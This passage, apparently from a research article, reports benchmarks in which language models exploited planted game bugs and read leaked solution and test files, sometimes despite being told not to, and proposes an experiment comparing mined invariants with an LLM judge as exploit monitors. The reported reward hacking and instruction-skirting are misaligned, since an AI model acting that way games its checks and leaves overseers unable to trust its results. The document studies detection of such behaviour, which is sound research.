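| Wordle | The game accepts short guesses and fills in the rest from the secret word | Every accepted guess has five letters |
| Sudoku | The game accepts zeros and ignores them when it checks for a win | Every digit placed is between 1 and 9 |
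| Minesweeper | Revealing the same cell twice shows where the mines are | No mine is visible before the game ends |

The rules in the last column are guesses, since nobody has mined invariants from these games. Daikon should be able to find the first, because sortedness is one of its standard templates. Finding the Minesweeper rule would require a trace that includes the number of visible mines, which a developer might not think to record.

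Twelve models played each game in five sequences of three plays, keeping their memory from one play to the next. On average, they exploited the logical bug in 34.8% of the sequences. The rate was 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7% for reading the solution and 3.8% for inserting text. Rates for the logical bugs ranged from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50% for Qwen 3.6 Plus, but each model played only about 25 sequences with a logical bug.

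In further experiments with five of the models, hacking generally became more common as the games became harder. Forbidding hacking reduced it but didn't stop it. In longer sequences of Wordle, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

The second version covers more realistic work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder called `admin` to 89 command-line tasks. The folder contains the official solution and the tests, as if left there by mistake, and a file watcher logs every read or write. A script can make the same change to any task in the same format, so adding environments takes little work, but it plants only leaked files and no logical bugs.

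Five models attempted every task under five different instructions. Of the 2,183 runs that finished, 359 (16.4%) used the folder.

| Added instruction | Runs that used the folder | Lowest rate for a model | Highest rate for a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% | 23% | 48% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 26% | 12% | 60% |
| Don't exploit an information leak | 14% | 2% | 52% |
| Don't access solution or test files | 2% | 0% | 7% |
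| Don't read the `admin` folder | 4% | 0% | 16% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in every row. Roth and colleagues consider the second row the most realistic, because developers can tell an agent not to cheat but can't name a leak they don't know about.

A flag proves that the agent opened the file, but not that it meant to cheat. In one run without an added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. In a different run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, and reasoned that running the solution might still be allowed. The flags also miss any exploit that the researchers didn't plant, so the true rates could be higher.

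### A proposed experiment

Mined invariants can be compared with a judge on equal terms by using planted exploits. No published study appears to have made this comparison. The following design is a proposal.

1. **Plant the bugs.** Collect 50 environments, including text games, physics simulations and coding tasks. For each, make two copies with a different logical bug in each copy, for a total of 100 bugs. The people who plant them shouldn't know which templates the miner uses. Hidden functions flag every use of a bug, and neither detector can see the flags.
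2. **Mine the rules.** Record moderately good players in the copies with bugs, because real developers wouldn't have a repaired version. Use the flags to remove every run that exploited a bug, and mine the rest.
3. **Produce exploits and skilled honest play.** Train agents in the copies with bugs until some of them learn the exploits. Train others in versions without the planted bugs until they play much better than the recorded players. Alarms on this second group are false unless the original environment had a bug of its own.
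4. **Run the judge.** Give a strong language model the same traces, the task description and a few clean runs for comparison. Test it with and without the agent's reasoning.
5. **Test transfer.** Mine rules from 40 environments and check them in the other ten, first with no new recordings and then with ten clean runs from each. Repeat this with a different ten until every environment has been in the unseen group once.

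The researchers should choose the templates and settings on the five TextArena games and use the 100 bugs only for the final test. They could compare Daikon's general templates with a small set designed around known exploits, as Trace2Inv's templates reflect what thieves tend to do. To help the rules transfer, they could state them about types of object, as TrainCheck does.

The five existing bugs are too few for the main test. A detector that catches only 55% of such bugs would still catch all five about 5% of the time. With 100 bugs, the margin of error would be roughly 10 percentage points.

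Measuring the false alarm rate takes more data. In the earlier example, a monitor could flag at most about one honest episode in 11,000 for half of its alarms to be real. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent honest episodes, researchers can be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a detector meets this standard would therefore take about 33,000 skilled honest episodes with no false alarms.

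The comparison is fair only if both detectors raise false alarms equally often. Researchers can adjust the judge's threshold until it flags the same share of honest episodes as the invariants do, then count the exploits each detector catches. They should count by bug as well as by episode, since one easy bug that agents exploit thousands of times could otherwise dominate the result. They should also count how many exploiting episodes occur before the first alarm, because the agent learns from each one.

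Invariants may catch invented bugs more easily than real ones. Most of the five invented bugs in TextArena let the player break a well-known rule of the game, and a miner could easily learn such rules from honest play. The Q\*bert bug was not of this kind, as far as anyone knows. Some of the 100 test bugs should therefore be real ones that developers have fixed, put back into the code as Varvaressos did with video games. Results for real and invented bugs should be reported separately.

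Researchers could also use the flags to test the effect of contamination directly. They could put exploiting runs back into the recordings, at first one in 1,000 and then one in 100, and mine the rules again each time. They could do this with both Daikon and a miner that tolerates a few exceptions, and compare the two. The catch rate with some contamination is probably closer to what developers would get in practice.
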